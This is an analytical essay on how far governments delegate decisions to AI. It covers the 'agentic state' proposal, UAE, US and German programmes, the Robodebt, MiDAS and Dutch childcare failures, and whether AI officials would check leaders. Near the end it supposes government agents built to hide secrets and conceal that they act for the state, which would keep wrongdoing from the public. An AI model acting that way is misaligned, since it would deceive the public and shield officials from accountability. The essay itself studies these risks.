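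How much authority a government hands to AI depends on what has to happen before the AI's output affects anyone. Delegation has four levels, from least to most: drafting, recommending, deciding with appeal, and deciding without review. In a housing benefit office, for example, AI could draft a letter for a caseworker who has already decided to refuse a claim, or recommend a refusal that takes effect only if the caseworker agrees. It could also refuse the claim itself, either leaving the claimant to appeal to a person or leaving no practical way for anyone to overturn the refusal.

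### The "agentic state"

In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that governments should move most of their routine work to AI agents. The white paper, from a government technology centre in Berlin, covers ten areas of government, including casework, crisis response, lawmaking and procurement. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, was Estonia's chief information officer.

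In casework, AI agents would process files, while officials would set targets, handle exceptions and oversee the most important decisions. An agent might have to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days, or process routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. In procurement, a government's agents would negotiate with suppliers' agents within set price limits. In an emergency, agents would send out repair teams and answer calls for help before any official could react.

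Under the most radical proposal, legislators would set broad goals, and AI agents would keep adjusting the specific legal rules and thresholds with little or no human involvement. A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below a dangerous level at the lowest total cost, and the agent would then bargain with companies' agents over how much each company would cut.

Ilves and colleagues expect AI agents to save governments and companies large sums. Estonia has spent millions of euros redesigning its services around events such as the birth of a child, but agents could assemble a service for each person at almost no extra cost. An agent could also check a company's records continuously and report to the regulator only whether the company complies. The paper puts the cost of compliance and reporting in the European Union at up to 3.5% of GDP.

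These figures are all targets or estimates of present waste, and Ilves and colleagues say that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. Accuracy of 97% would mean 3,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000 claims, which could be better or worse than caseworkers manage now. An agent told to approve 90% of permits within ten days could meet that target by approving buildings it should refuse. Ilves and colleagues also say the agent must enforce planning and climate rules rigorously, but missed deadlines are much easier to measure than poor enforcement.

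Consistency is a weaker argument for using agents than speed. Agents could apply the same rules to everyone, and logging every decision would make it harder for corrupt officials to do favours. But Ilves and colleagues also want agents to use judgement and tailor services to each person. Adapting the language to the claimant is harmless, but if an agent adapts the outcome, an auditor can no longer check for equal treatment by comparing cases that went through the same procedure.

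They propose that the law tie every agent to a responsible person or institution. Agents would log their reasoning, governments would publish error rates, and people could contest or override high-risk decisions. The state would own the register of authorised agents and the means to switch them off. These measures would give a tribunal or parliament somebody to question, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

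Several of the hardest questions remain open, however. Ilves and colleagues ask when an agent's output becomes a valid official act, and whether a government should have to justify insisting on human review. They also ask whether a "right to a human" should be absolute or come with a longer wait or a fee. A fee that a property developer would hardly notice could stop a housing benefit claimant from appealing. A successor paper in October 2025 extended the proposal to twelve areas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

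### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the most ambitious national programme. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He said he would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted it, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM.

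The first agents, which the government launched in May, are more modest. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes four of them. One supports procurement teams, one helps tax auditors verify data, and one finds information for customer service staff. The fourth helps technicians solve problems and also manages IT services, so it may do some work unaided.

The government also plans to train all 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to use agents. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's executive committee, said that they would then have the productive capacity of 800,000, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). He said AI would free people rather than replace them. But if each employee did ten times as much work, an official who now spends an hour on a case would have six minutes, so the government could keep everyone employed and still leave hardly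 anyone enough time to make decisions.

In September the UAE Cabinet introduced an AI adviser made up of 32 assistants. They analyse policies and draft laws, compare them with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers can still reject the advice, but a minister whose assessment depends on adopting AI has some reason not to do so often.

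On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Two days later the government named 17 Emirati and foreign partners that will supply the technology (Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*). An assistant called Mira will let people deal with the government in their own words from March 2027. Seven months into the two years, the government has not yet shown that agents are making many decisions.

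### What the 50% target measures

The UAE's target has become vaguer. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making, but the November strategy calls for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the technology "assistive AI", though this may only be a translation choice. The government may not have lowered its ambitions, since The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) still describes FedAI as a way to manage government processes with little human intervention.

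Whether the government counts services or transactions also matters. The UAE has 1,633 digital services, which handled more than 308 million transactions in the past year. The government could convert half of the services, about 817, by choosing ones that few people use, or reach half of the transactions, about 154 million, by converting only a few very busy services. Neither count would measure how many decisions agents make, because a service in which AI only fills in the form would count the same as one in which AI grants the permit.

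Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the UAE's target of using agentic AI to power half of government operations is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

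The other targets are also hard to check. In May Al Gergawi promised that complex decisions would be ten times as fast and 100% more accurate, but accuracy cannot double if officials already get more than half of their decisions right. The November strategy's target is to cut the time government operations take by at least half, so they would need to be only twice as fast, not ten times.

### Checks on the UAE programme

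Everyone in charge of the programme belongs to the executive. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, supervises it, and WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) reports that each minister heads the team in their own ministry. Ministers face consequences if they fail, but they answer to the country's rulers, who want the programme to move fast.

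Voters in the UAE can't remove its rulers. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, and an electorate they select chooses the other half. The council can question ministers and discuss bills, but it can't block legislation. Courts can hear complaints against official decisions, and the president appoints the judges of the Federal Supreme Court with the approval of the other rulers.

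These limits matter most to foreigners, who make up nearly nine in ten residents and have no vote even for the council. Many can stay only while they hold a work permit, and Mira's first tasks include issuing and renewing those permits. Internal audit could catch mistakes before anyone had to go to court, but the government plans to move that to agents too.

### The United States

The United States has many separate AI projects but no target for handing decisions to AI. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The government is also losing staff, but for reasons other than AI.

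The Department of Transportation has gone furthest in letting AI draft regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to write them. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. The department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough". One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at a demonstration appeared to lack the text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

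Some of the department's own staff called the plan irresponsible, because the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

A draft rule has no legal force. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, consider public comments and justify the final version, and courts can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or badly explained. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the department's plan would still leave the real decisions to AI, with people doing little more than proofreading. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, expects judges to scrutinise rules more closely if agencies use AI heavily,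 because an agency may be unable to show how the system reached its result (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026).

Public comment is a weaker safeguard if AI also reads the comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the same department uses agents to sort comments and detect whether they are favourable. Agencies have thousands of comments to get through, and machines have helped sort them for years. But an official could now approve a rule without reading the full draft or the objections to it.

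AI has also helped to decide who gets money. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that has since closed, asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. This became known only through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, Government Executive reports. Other agencies are more cautious. The tax service uses AI agents to process requests in several offices, including appeals, and their supplier says the agents won't pay out money or make final decisions (ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026)).

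Federal rules require agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and give people a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 such systems. Agencies reported an appeal process for only 16 of them, though others may have one that was not reported. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

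The number of federal employees fell by 255,000, or about 12%, between December 2024 and June 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis described in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed*. The administration set out to shrink the government, and AI had not already taken over these people's work. About 85% of those who left resigned or retired. AI may not fill the gap quickly. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body, expects agencies to use less AI over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts end (ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*).

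### Germany

Under a German law that took effect in 2017, a machine could issue an official decision by itself only if legislation specifically allowed it and the decision left no room for discretion. On this basis, tax offices gained the power to assess returns entirely by machine. If a taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated box, an official looks at the return. Any taxpayer can also object to the assessment and then go to court.

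This is real delegation, but to software that applies fixed rules. The agents that Ilves and colleagues have in mind would be useful where the rules leave room for judgement, and in those cases the German law required a person to decide.

### Placing the cases on the scale

| Level of delegation | Present uses | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | US transport rules; information for UAE customer service staff | Help with applications through Mira |
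| Recommending | UAE Cabinet adviser; UAE tax audit agent; ChatGPT's answers on US humanities grants | |
| Deciding with appeal | German tax assessments | Permits and benefits in the "agentic state"; the UAE's April target, if people can appeal in practice |
| Deciding without review | No clear case among these governments | Low-risk decisions in the "agentic state", if governments guarantee appeals only for high-risk ones |

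The humanities grants are the hardest case to classify. Officials cancelled the grants, so ChatGPT formally only gave advice. But its answers were limited to 120 characters, or about twenty words, which is too short to give reasons that an official could check. If officials simply followed the answers, ChatGPT was in effect deciding. The grant holders' remedy was to sue.

Governments' own descriptions are an unreliable guide to how much they delegate to AI, and are likely to overstate it in some cases and understate it in others. A UAE minister who has to reach the 50% target has a reason to count an AI assistant as a transformed service. Because American agencies have to test high-impact systems, they have a reason to say that a system only supports a human decision.

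A use of AI can also move along the scale without any change in the rules. Suppose ten officials each work seven and a half hours a day and together review 100 recommendations daily, which gives them 45 minutes for each. If two officials leave and faster software triples the number of recommendations, the remaining eight have 12 minutes for each. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already said that staff cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each automated decision (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position has to hire people, accept delays or let recommendations take effect unread.

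## What went wrong when governments automated decisions before?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits, and simple errors led them to wrongly accuse a very large number of people. In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers raised doubts before the schemes were fully running, yet the Australian scheme lasted over four years and the Dutch practice about ten. The accused had to prove the government wrong, and those who could have stopped the schemes often had reasons not to look closely.

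### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often told the tax office only a worker's total pay for the year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, and the person couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded money back.

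Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she lawfully claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. The software spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, or A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified version of the real rules), someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to only A$100. She appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. The department usually added a 10% penalty, so it would ask her for A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings from July to December, but she claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt.

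Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, points out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), took evidence from ministers and officials. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints its overview, describes the department's earlier process. Compliance officers used to select about 20,000 files a year where the discrepancies looked worst. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt left that work to recipients, who had to account for earnings from as far back as five years. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months,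 and some of their employers had since closed.

The department also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters, so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted it. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

Officials could have predicted the result. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. If that sample and the pilots were typical, 600 of every 1,000 people would not reply, and averaging would give the wrong figure for about 570 of them.

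### Why Robodebt lasted so long

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, raised the first known objection in late 2014, when they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In response, the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 omitted any mention of averaging. It also stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

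The public found out in December 2016, when newspapers and social media filled with stories of false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about the averaging. By July 2017 the minister knew of at least two suicides that relatives had linked to the scheme. He had improved the website and brought back a manual step before each averaged debt, but he kept the averaging.

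Several bodies could have stopped the scheme in 2017. One of them, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about its legal basis. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over, falsely claiming that the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised technical faults but accepted that the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited it as proof for two years. In Bovens's terms, the department had explained itself to a forum, but the explanation was false and the forum's approval then protected the scheme.

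Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging a person's income could not prove that they owed a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but the department did not make one. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't use them. An outside law firm also concluded in a draft of August 2018 that the averaging was unlawful, but nobody had the draft finalised.

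Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages could not establish a debt without other evidence. The minister stopped the practice on 19 November 2019, and the government settled the second case with a court declaration that matched the Solicitor-General's advice.

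The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, a later minister, said there were 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme was meant to be the main part of a package saving A$1.7 billion over five years. It has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reports. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800. People who want their losses assessed individually will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

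Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved work on the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts can't hear the key admissions they made to investigators. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says it is unclear what they will suffer beyond damage to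 their reputations.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the even more serious accusation of fraud. In October 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' records. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that the software spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden earnings in March.

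MiDAS sent anyone it flagged a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency also cut about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MiDAS.

The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

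Claimants and legal aid lawyers raised the alarm, and some of them sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August and then reviewed its past cases. In a first batch of about 22,000 automatic findings, 93% were wrong, and in the completed review of about 40,000, 85% were. Staff had taken some part in another 22,600 findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. Altogether the agency had wrongly found fraud about 44,000 times, though some of these claimants had made honest mistakes and may still have owed money. It refunded roughly $21 million.

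Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman filed a class action on 9 September 2015, according to a court record from the Michigan Supreme Court (2021). The state argued that he had missed the deadline for suing it, six months after the event. A lower court agreed in 2017, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 2019. Gongwer, a state politics news service, describes the argument as a technicality. The court's final ruling, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), let the claimants seek damages for breach of their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn. The governor had moved the agency's director to another post in 2017.

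### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance pays much of the cost of care for working parents, and those on low incomes receive the most. The tax office paid it in advance and checked claims afterwards, sometimes five years later. If the office found that a signature was missing or that a parent hadn't paid their full share of the cost, it reclaimed the entire year's allowance.

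Suppose care costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parents pay only €500 of their €1,000 share. A proportionate rule might ask them for €500, but under the all-or-nothing rule they owed €9,000. If the tax office also decided they had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused them a payment plan based on their income. They then had to pay €375 a month for two years, and the office could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The office rejected about two-thirds of requests for income-based plans on these grounds, often without a second official checking. One common reason was that parents had reported late that the childcare had ended.

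*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces the rule to a choice by officials. In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel an allowance completely. He advised judging each case on its merits and saw room for partial payments, but thought the strict reading could be argued. The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld it for years.

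From 2013 the tax office used a risk model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and picked out suspicious ones. Officials then checked those by hand, but they were not free to treat a small mistake as minor. In 2004 the Council of State's advisers had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the government rejected it, in effect because the tax office had to "operate like a machine" to handle so many payments.

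Officials also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. They assumed that 80% of parents in such a group were in the wrong, although the inquiry found no figures to support this. Even by that assumption, about 46 of the 232 families in the best-known case were innocent. Investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency itself.

A minister received letters from parents in December 2013. The National Ombudsman described how the 232 families had been treated in a report in August 2017, but ministers took it for an isolated case. The all-or-nothing rule ended in October 2019, when two state secretaries (junior ministers) decided to replace it and the Council of State reversed its own case law.

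The Dutch tax office labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters, and the government promised each family at least €30,000 in compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, which puts the minimum bill at €1.2 billion. The authorities also removed hundreds of children from their homes as a result of the scandal, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

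Dutch politicians faced greater consequences than those in Australia or Michigan, at least formally. One left office in 2019, and the entire government resigned in January 2021. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, his party won the election two months later, and he led the next government too.

### How long correction took

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare allowance |
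|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Claimants' lawyers, by April 2015 | State Advocate, 2009 |
| Practice began | 2015 | October 2013 | About 2010 |
| Practice ended | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| What ended it | Two Federal Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | The agency's own decision, during a lawsuit | Ministers' decision and a court ruling |
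| Compensation | Refunds from 2020, payments continuing into 2028 | Refunds by 2017, settlement in 2022 | Many parents still waiting in 2024 |

Michigan was the quickest to stop, but it then resisted paying damages for seven years. A government can cancel a debt quickly, but it can't easily restore a lost home, marriage or childhood. In the Netherlands, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) quotes a couple who were still trying to get their children back from foster care more than four years after the rule ended.

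Checks on these systems worked worst when they dealt with people one at a time. Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts, and the Dutch government treated 232 families as an exception. In both countries, the practice ended only after a case or an inquiry challenged the rule itself.

### What the three schemes had in common

Robodebt was built on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. By 27 January 2017, about four months after its full launch, the software had applied that assumption to 99,404 people. A caseworker who believed the same thing would have harmed only her own clients, and a colleague or an employer's records might have shown her the mistake.

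Each government also saved work by making citizens prove that they had done nothing wrong. In Australia and Michigan, the software counted a failure to reply as evidence against the person. People who had moved house, were ill or couldn't use the website were the least likely to reply, and none of these things has any bearing on whether a person owes money. Dutch parents could send in documents, but officials assumed they were lying and handled objections so slowly that the debts fell due first.

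Nobody had to take responsibility for the whole scheme. In Australia, one department ran Robodebt and another was responsible for the law it broke. Human Services hired the consultants PwC to help fix Robodebt, and PwC wrote a critical report, but the head of the department decided that the firm should not deliver it. In the Netherlands, tax officials suggested in 2014 that parents should repay only the contribution they had missed. The social affairs ministry, which controlled the policy, did not want to change the law, and neither minister pursued the suggestion. In Michigan, claimants had to sue both officials and software companies to find out who was responsible.

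All of these governments had a financial reason to continue. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same sum every year from incorrect claims. The Australian government had already included Robodebt's savings in its budget, so an official who questioned the averaging was also putting those savings at risk.

### Whether automation was to blame

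People designed these schemes and defended them, and the software did what they intended. Robodebt's central calculation was a division anyone could do on paper. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was older than the risk model and would have ruined families even without it. The ministers who wanted savings and the officials who hid legal advice would still have been there without the computers.

Nor did human involvement guarantee a fair decision. In Michigan, staff took part in 22,600 fraud findings and still got 44% of them wrong. That is about half the error rate of the automatic findings, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Australia ran a version of Robodebt by hand in 2015 with the same reliance on tax data, and the manual step that the minister added in 2017 didn't make an averaged debt lawful. A person who has to apply a bad rule will produce bad decisions more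 slowly. (Whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes when they are free to overrule it is a separate matter.)

Before Robodebt, the slowness of manual review gave people some real protection. Officers had to examine each file, so the department could do only about 20,000 reviews a year and had to choose the cases where a debt was most likely. Automation made weaker cases worth pursuing. Robodebt's planners wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years under the old system. Officials could have had the same bad idea without software, but they could not have carried it out on anything like that scale.

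### What carries over to present AI

Today's AI agents could avoid Robodebt's particular mistake. An agent can read payslips, write to an employer and find that the woman's wages stopped in December. It could also give her a plain explanation of how it reached a figure, which Robodebt's notices never included. Gathering evidence was the expensive part of the old reviews, and if agents make it cheap, a government has less reason to make claimants do it.

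The main problem in Australia was that the department went ahead because the scheme promised savings, even though its own evidence showed that averages were nearly always inaccurate. Officials with the same targets could tell an AI agent to accept averages, or to treat an unanswered letter as an admission, and the agent's letters might be far more convincing.

Some mistakes would also be harder to correct. Robodebt used one simple rule, so a court could settle hundreds of thousands of cases by declaring that rule unlawful. A language model that assesses each file separately may leave no such rule to challenge. Two claimants with similar wages might lose for different stated reasons, and their lawyers would struggle to show that they had suffered the same wrong. Governments that want agents to use judgement, as Ilves and colleagues propose, would face this problem far more often than governments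 that automate only arithmetic.

The Dutch risk model is the closest of these systems to modern AI, and it was the hardest to examine. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority concluded that using this indicator was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The parliamentary inquiry did not investigate risk profiles because they were outside its remit. A model that learns from past decisions can also preserve the faults in them. If officials have recorded careless parents as fraudsters, the model will flag similar parents.

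Australia has been slow to act on its own experience. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear path to review, and a body to audit the systems. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), from the Vietnamese news agency outlet Tin Tức TTXVN, reports that there is still no binding framework more than three years later. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would make agencies tell people when a machine has decided their case, explain the decision and offer a review. The government still uses an automated tool to decide how much home care older people receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, says the tool regularly underestimates what they need and that the human assessors may not correct it.

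## Do human officials check those in power, and would AI officials?

Human officials are an unreliable check on leaders. They sometimes stop a leader from breaking the law, but more often they slow the leader down or reveal afterwards what happened. Government lawyers failed to stop Robodebt, for example, but they had put their doubts in writing, so the Royal Commission could later establish who had known what. AI officials would do these things only if somebody had designed them to, and a government has little reason to buy a machine that might disobey it.

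### How staff constrain a leader

Leaders can do very little without staff, who can refuse an order, ask for its legal basis, resign, leak documents or testify later. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, adds in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that civil servants may delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants. According to O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, officials might resist because the law protects them from punishment for refusing to break it, a later administration could prosecute them for breaking it, and they have their own moral and political commitments.

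In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding Nixon's tape recordings in the Watergate investigation. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. The two refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. Nixon resigned the following August.

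Soldiers have a mixed record too. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American troops killed several hundred unarmed villagers. Many soldiers obeyed orders to shoot, and a few refused. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, had the villagers flown out and reported the killing. The army concealed the massacre until a former soldier, Ronald Ridenhour, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon a year later.

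Refusal is most effective when a plan needs many people at once. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Suppose a plan needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose that 20 copies of one AI model do the work, and there is a 10% chance that the model would refuse. The copies will usually all give the same answer, so the plan has about a 90% chance of going ahead. Real officials are less independent than this, because leaders choose loyal people for sensitive work and people take their cue from colleagues. A leader can also replace someone who refuses, as Nixon did. The real gap is therefore probably smaller, but the leader who uses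 copies is still more likely to succeed.

### The unitary artificial executive

American lawyers have argued for two centuries about the "unitary executive", the theory that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein points out that no president could do this, whatever the constitution allowed. One person can't supervise nearly 3 million employees, and presidents have had time to form a view on only perhaps 20 or 30 big issues.

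He thinks AI could remove this limit. An administration would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and then use it to check every memo and recommendation in every agency. The model could also supply a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as the labelling of organic food. The president would occasionally review a few of its decisions to keep it accurate.

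Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI could strengthen a president. AI-driven attacks could justify permanent emergency powers, automated surveillance could catch every breach of the law, personalised propaganda could drown out critics, and secret military systems could act before Congress knew. These extend what a president can do, whereas control over staff determines whether anyone inside the government can object.

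Some of the tools already exist. In early 2025 the cost-cutting office DOGE used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new terms or resign. DOGE later used AI to judge whether the work employees reported each week was essential. Meta could not have prevented DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can download the model and run it.

Running an agency takes far more than sorting emails, however, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. Technical limits are becoming less of an obstacle. Rozenshtein expected AI to build large software projects by 2030 at the latest, and AI agents built a working operating system in 2026. But governments install AI systems much more slowly than companies develop them.

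It is also doubtful that the president would be in control. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a week and the president checks 20 of them. A fault that affects one decision in a thousand would harm 1,000 people every week but would turn up in the president's sample about once a year. Real control might pass to the few people who train the model and write its instructions.

AI officials would also expose less wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues note that My Lai, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and many other scandals became public only because employees spoke up. Developers would build government AI agents to protect secrets, so officials might give them the most controversial work. An agent acting online might not reveal that it belonged to the government, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

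### Changing policy with one instruction

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are more concerned with speed. They compare the civil service to ballast, because its size and continuity keep the state steady when a new leader wants to turn it sharply. An executive order often has no effect until thousands of people change what they do, and cutting the US federal workforce by 12% took a year and a half. If AI agents did the work, a leader could change their rules or replace the model in an afternoon.

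If AI did officials' work, one new prompt could make a benefits system favour one group over another, or send inspectors to a company that had criticised the president. Congress might not be able to prevent this by writing better laws, since every law leaves some room for discretion. Whoever wrote the prompt would hold all the discretion that many officials now share, including career staff who usually outlast the president who appointed their superiors.

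### The case for obedient officials

But a president elected on a lawful promise has a better claim to decide policy than an unelected official who dislikes the policy and works slowly. Officials can also use their discretion for bad ends. For decades before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, local registrars in the American South used theirs to keep Black citizens from voting. Obedient agents could have registered everyone the law entitled to vote.

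Most critics of AI government accept part of this argument. Schneier and Sanders say that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly, and Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) adds that a different administration could use the same technology for the public's benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues see advantages in a president who can carry out a programme. Rozenshtein takes the argument from the Supreme Court, which has stressed that the whole nation elects the president, but he rejects its conclusion. If national election is why the president should control the executive, an AI that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions would seem ideal, and he treats this as a reason to doubt the theory.

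The democratic argument is strongest for policies that voters actually chose. Few people choose a president over wetland permits, so a model's prediction of what the president would think of them has no mandate from voters. Congress is elected too, and a president who uses agents to get around its laws thwarts voters as much as a stubborn official would. In a country such as the United Arab Emirates, where voters can't remove the rulers, obedient agents would only make the state more responsive to the rulers.

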